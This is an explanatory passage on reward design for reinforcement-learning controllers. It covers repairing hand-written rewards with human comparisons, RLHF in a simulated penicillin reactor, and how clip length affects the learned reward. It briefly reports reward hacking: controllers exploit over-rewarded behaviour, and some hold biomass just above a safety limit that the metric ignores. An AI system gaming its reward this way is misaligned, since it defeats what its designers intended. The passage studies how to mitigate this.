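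Once a program can fit a reward to comparisons, the expert may not need to write a formula at all. A hand-written reward still contains useful knowledge, though. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and use comparisons to learn a correction g:

$$r_{\text{repaired}}=r_{\text{written}}+g$$

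In one method, a person compares runs of the newly trained controller with runs of a reference controller, such as the one already in use. If the person prefers the reference run but the written reward is higher for the new one, the method tends to lower the new run's reward rather than raise the reference run's, because reward hacking usually exploits behaviour that is rewarded too highly. Where the person's preference already matches the written reward, the correction stays close to zero.

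Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their reward-repair method on the traffic, epidemic and insulin tasks, and on a small grid world. It matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone, and usually needed fewer comparisons. But in the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) similarly combined a written and a learned reward. They simulated a reactor in which microorganisms produce penicillin. Biomass has to stay below a limit so that the oxygen supply is sufficient. A conventional controller that plans ahead does this well but needs a lot of computation, so they trained a neural network to imitate it and then used reinforcement learning to improve the imperfect copy.

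Recorded runs were cut into 350 ten-minute clips, and 2,133 comparisons between clips were collected. Rules based on an expert's earlier choices decided the clear cases, such as preferring a clip that stayed within the biomass limit to one that exceeded it. The expert judged the rest, including whether to prefer more penicillin now or more biomass, which would produce penicillin faster later.

Gerold and colleagues trained 25 controllers with each reward and reported the best three. They measured performance by the return under the written reward, without its penalty for exceeding the limit. The table also includes rewards learned from shorter and longer clips, and a method that adjusts the controller from comparisons without learning a reward.

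| Controller or training signal | Best return | Average of best three | Limit violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 116.2 | – | 0 |
| Copy before improvement | 96.4 | – | 3 |
| Written reward | 108.9 | 106.3 | 0 |
| Learned reward, 10-minute clips | 106.8 | 105.6 | 0 |
| Written plus learned reward | 110.1 | 105.1 | 0 |
| Learned reward, 5-minute clips | 101.7 | 98.3 | 0 |
| Learned reward, 20-minute clips | 111.5 | 107.4 | 0 to 283 |
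| Learned reward, mixed clips | 108.4 | 108.3 | 0 |
| Comparisons without a reward | 112.2 | 111.1 | 1,575 to 4,376 |

The combined reward produced the best single controller among the three ten-minute designs, but the average over its best three was the lowest, so the evidence that it is better is weak. The measure is also biased towards the written reward, because it does not count any expert knowledge that the formula leaves out.

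The length of the clips had a clearer effect. One bad minute makes a whole clip lose the comparison, so a reward learned from long clips can't pinpoint which minute was at fault. Five-minute clips located the limit precisely but were too short to show the benefit of building up biomass. Twenty-minute clips showed that benefit, but two of the three best controllers trained on them broke the limit. Mixing the lengths gave consistently good returns with no violations.

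The controllers trained without a reward had high returns partly because they held the biomass slightly above the limit, which the measure did not penalise.

### The cost in time and the limits of human judgement

Inverse reward design needs no extra work from the expert after the reward is written, whereas comparisons can take hours. Gerold and colleagues prepared 2,133 comparisons for each of three clip lengths, and at ten seconds per comparison, each set would take about six hours. Rules reduced the work, but someone first had to derive them from the expert's choices. Ranking takes less work than comparing pairs, since putting 12 runs in order settles 66 pairs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* reports that practitioners with the score took about half as long to choose a reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the figure excludes the time needed to rank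 the examples.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that asking experts for comparisons would have been prohibitively expensive, so they had a program generate them all from the true reward, with some random errors. Their results therefore assume a judge who can evaluate an entire run, which in the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps. A doctor comparing two such runs might notice dangerously low blood sugar but would struggle to add up the smaller risks.

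Muslimani and colleagues proved that, in the limiting case of their smooth score, random mistakes do not change the best reward as long as every comparison is more likely to be right than wrong. The proof assumes that some candidate reward agrees with all the correct answers.

This condition fails when people cannot see what matters. In the positioning machine example, policy B tracks its target slightly better than policy A but wears the machine out much faster. Someone watching short videos would see the better tracking but not the wear, and would probably choose B almost every time. More comparisons would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer. If the machine has a wear sensor, the expert can show its readings beside the video, or put wear in the written part of the reward and use comparisons only for qualities that people can see.
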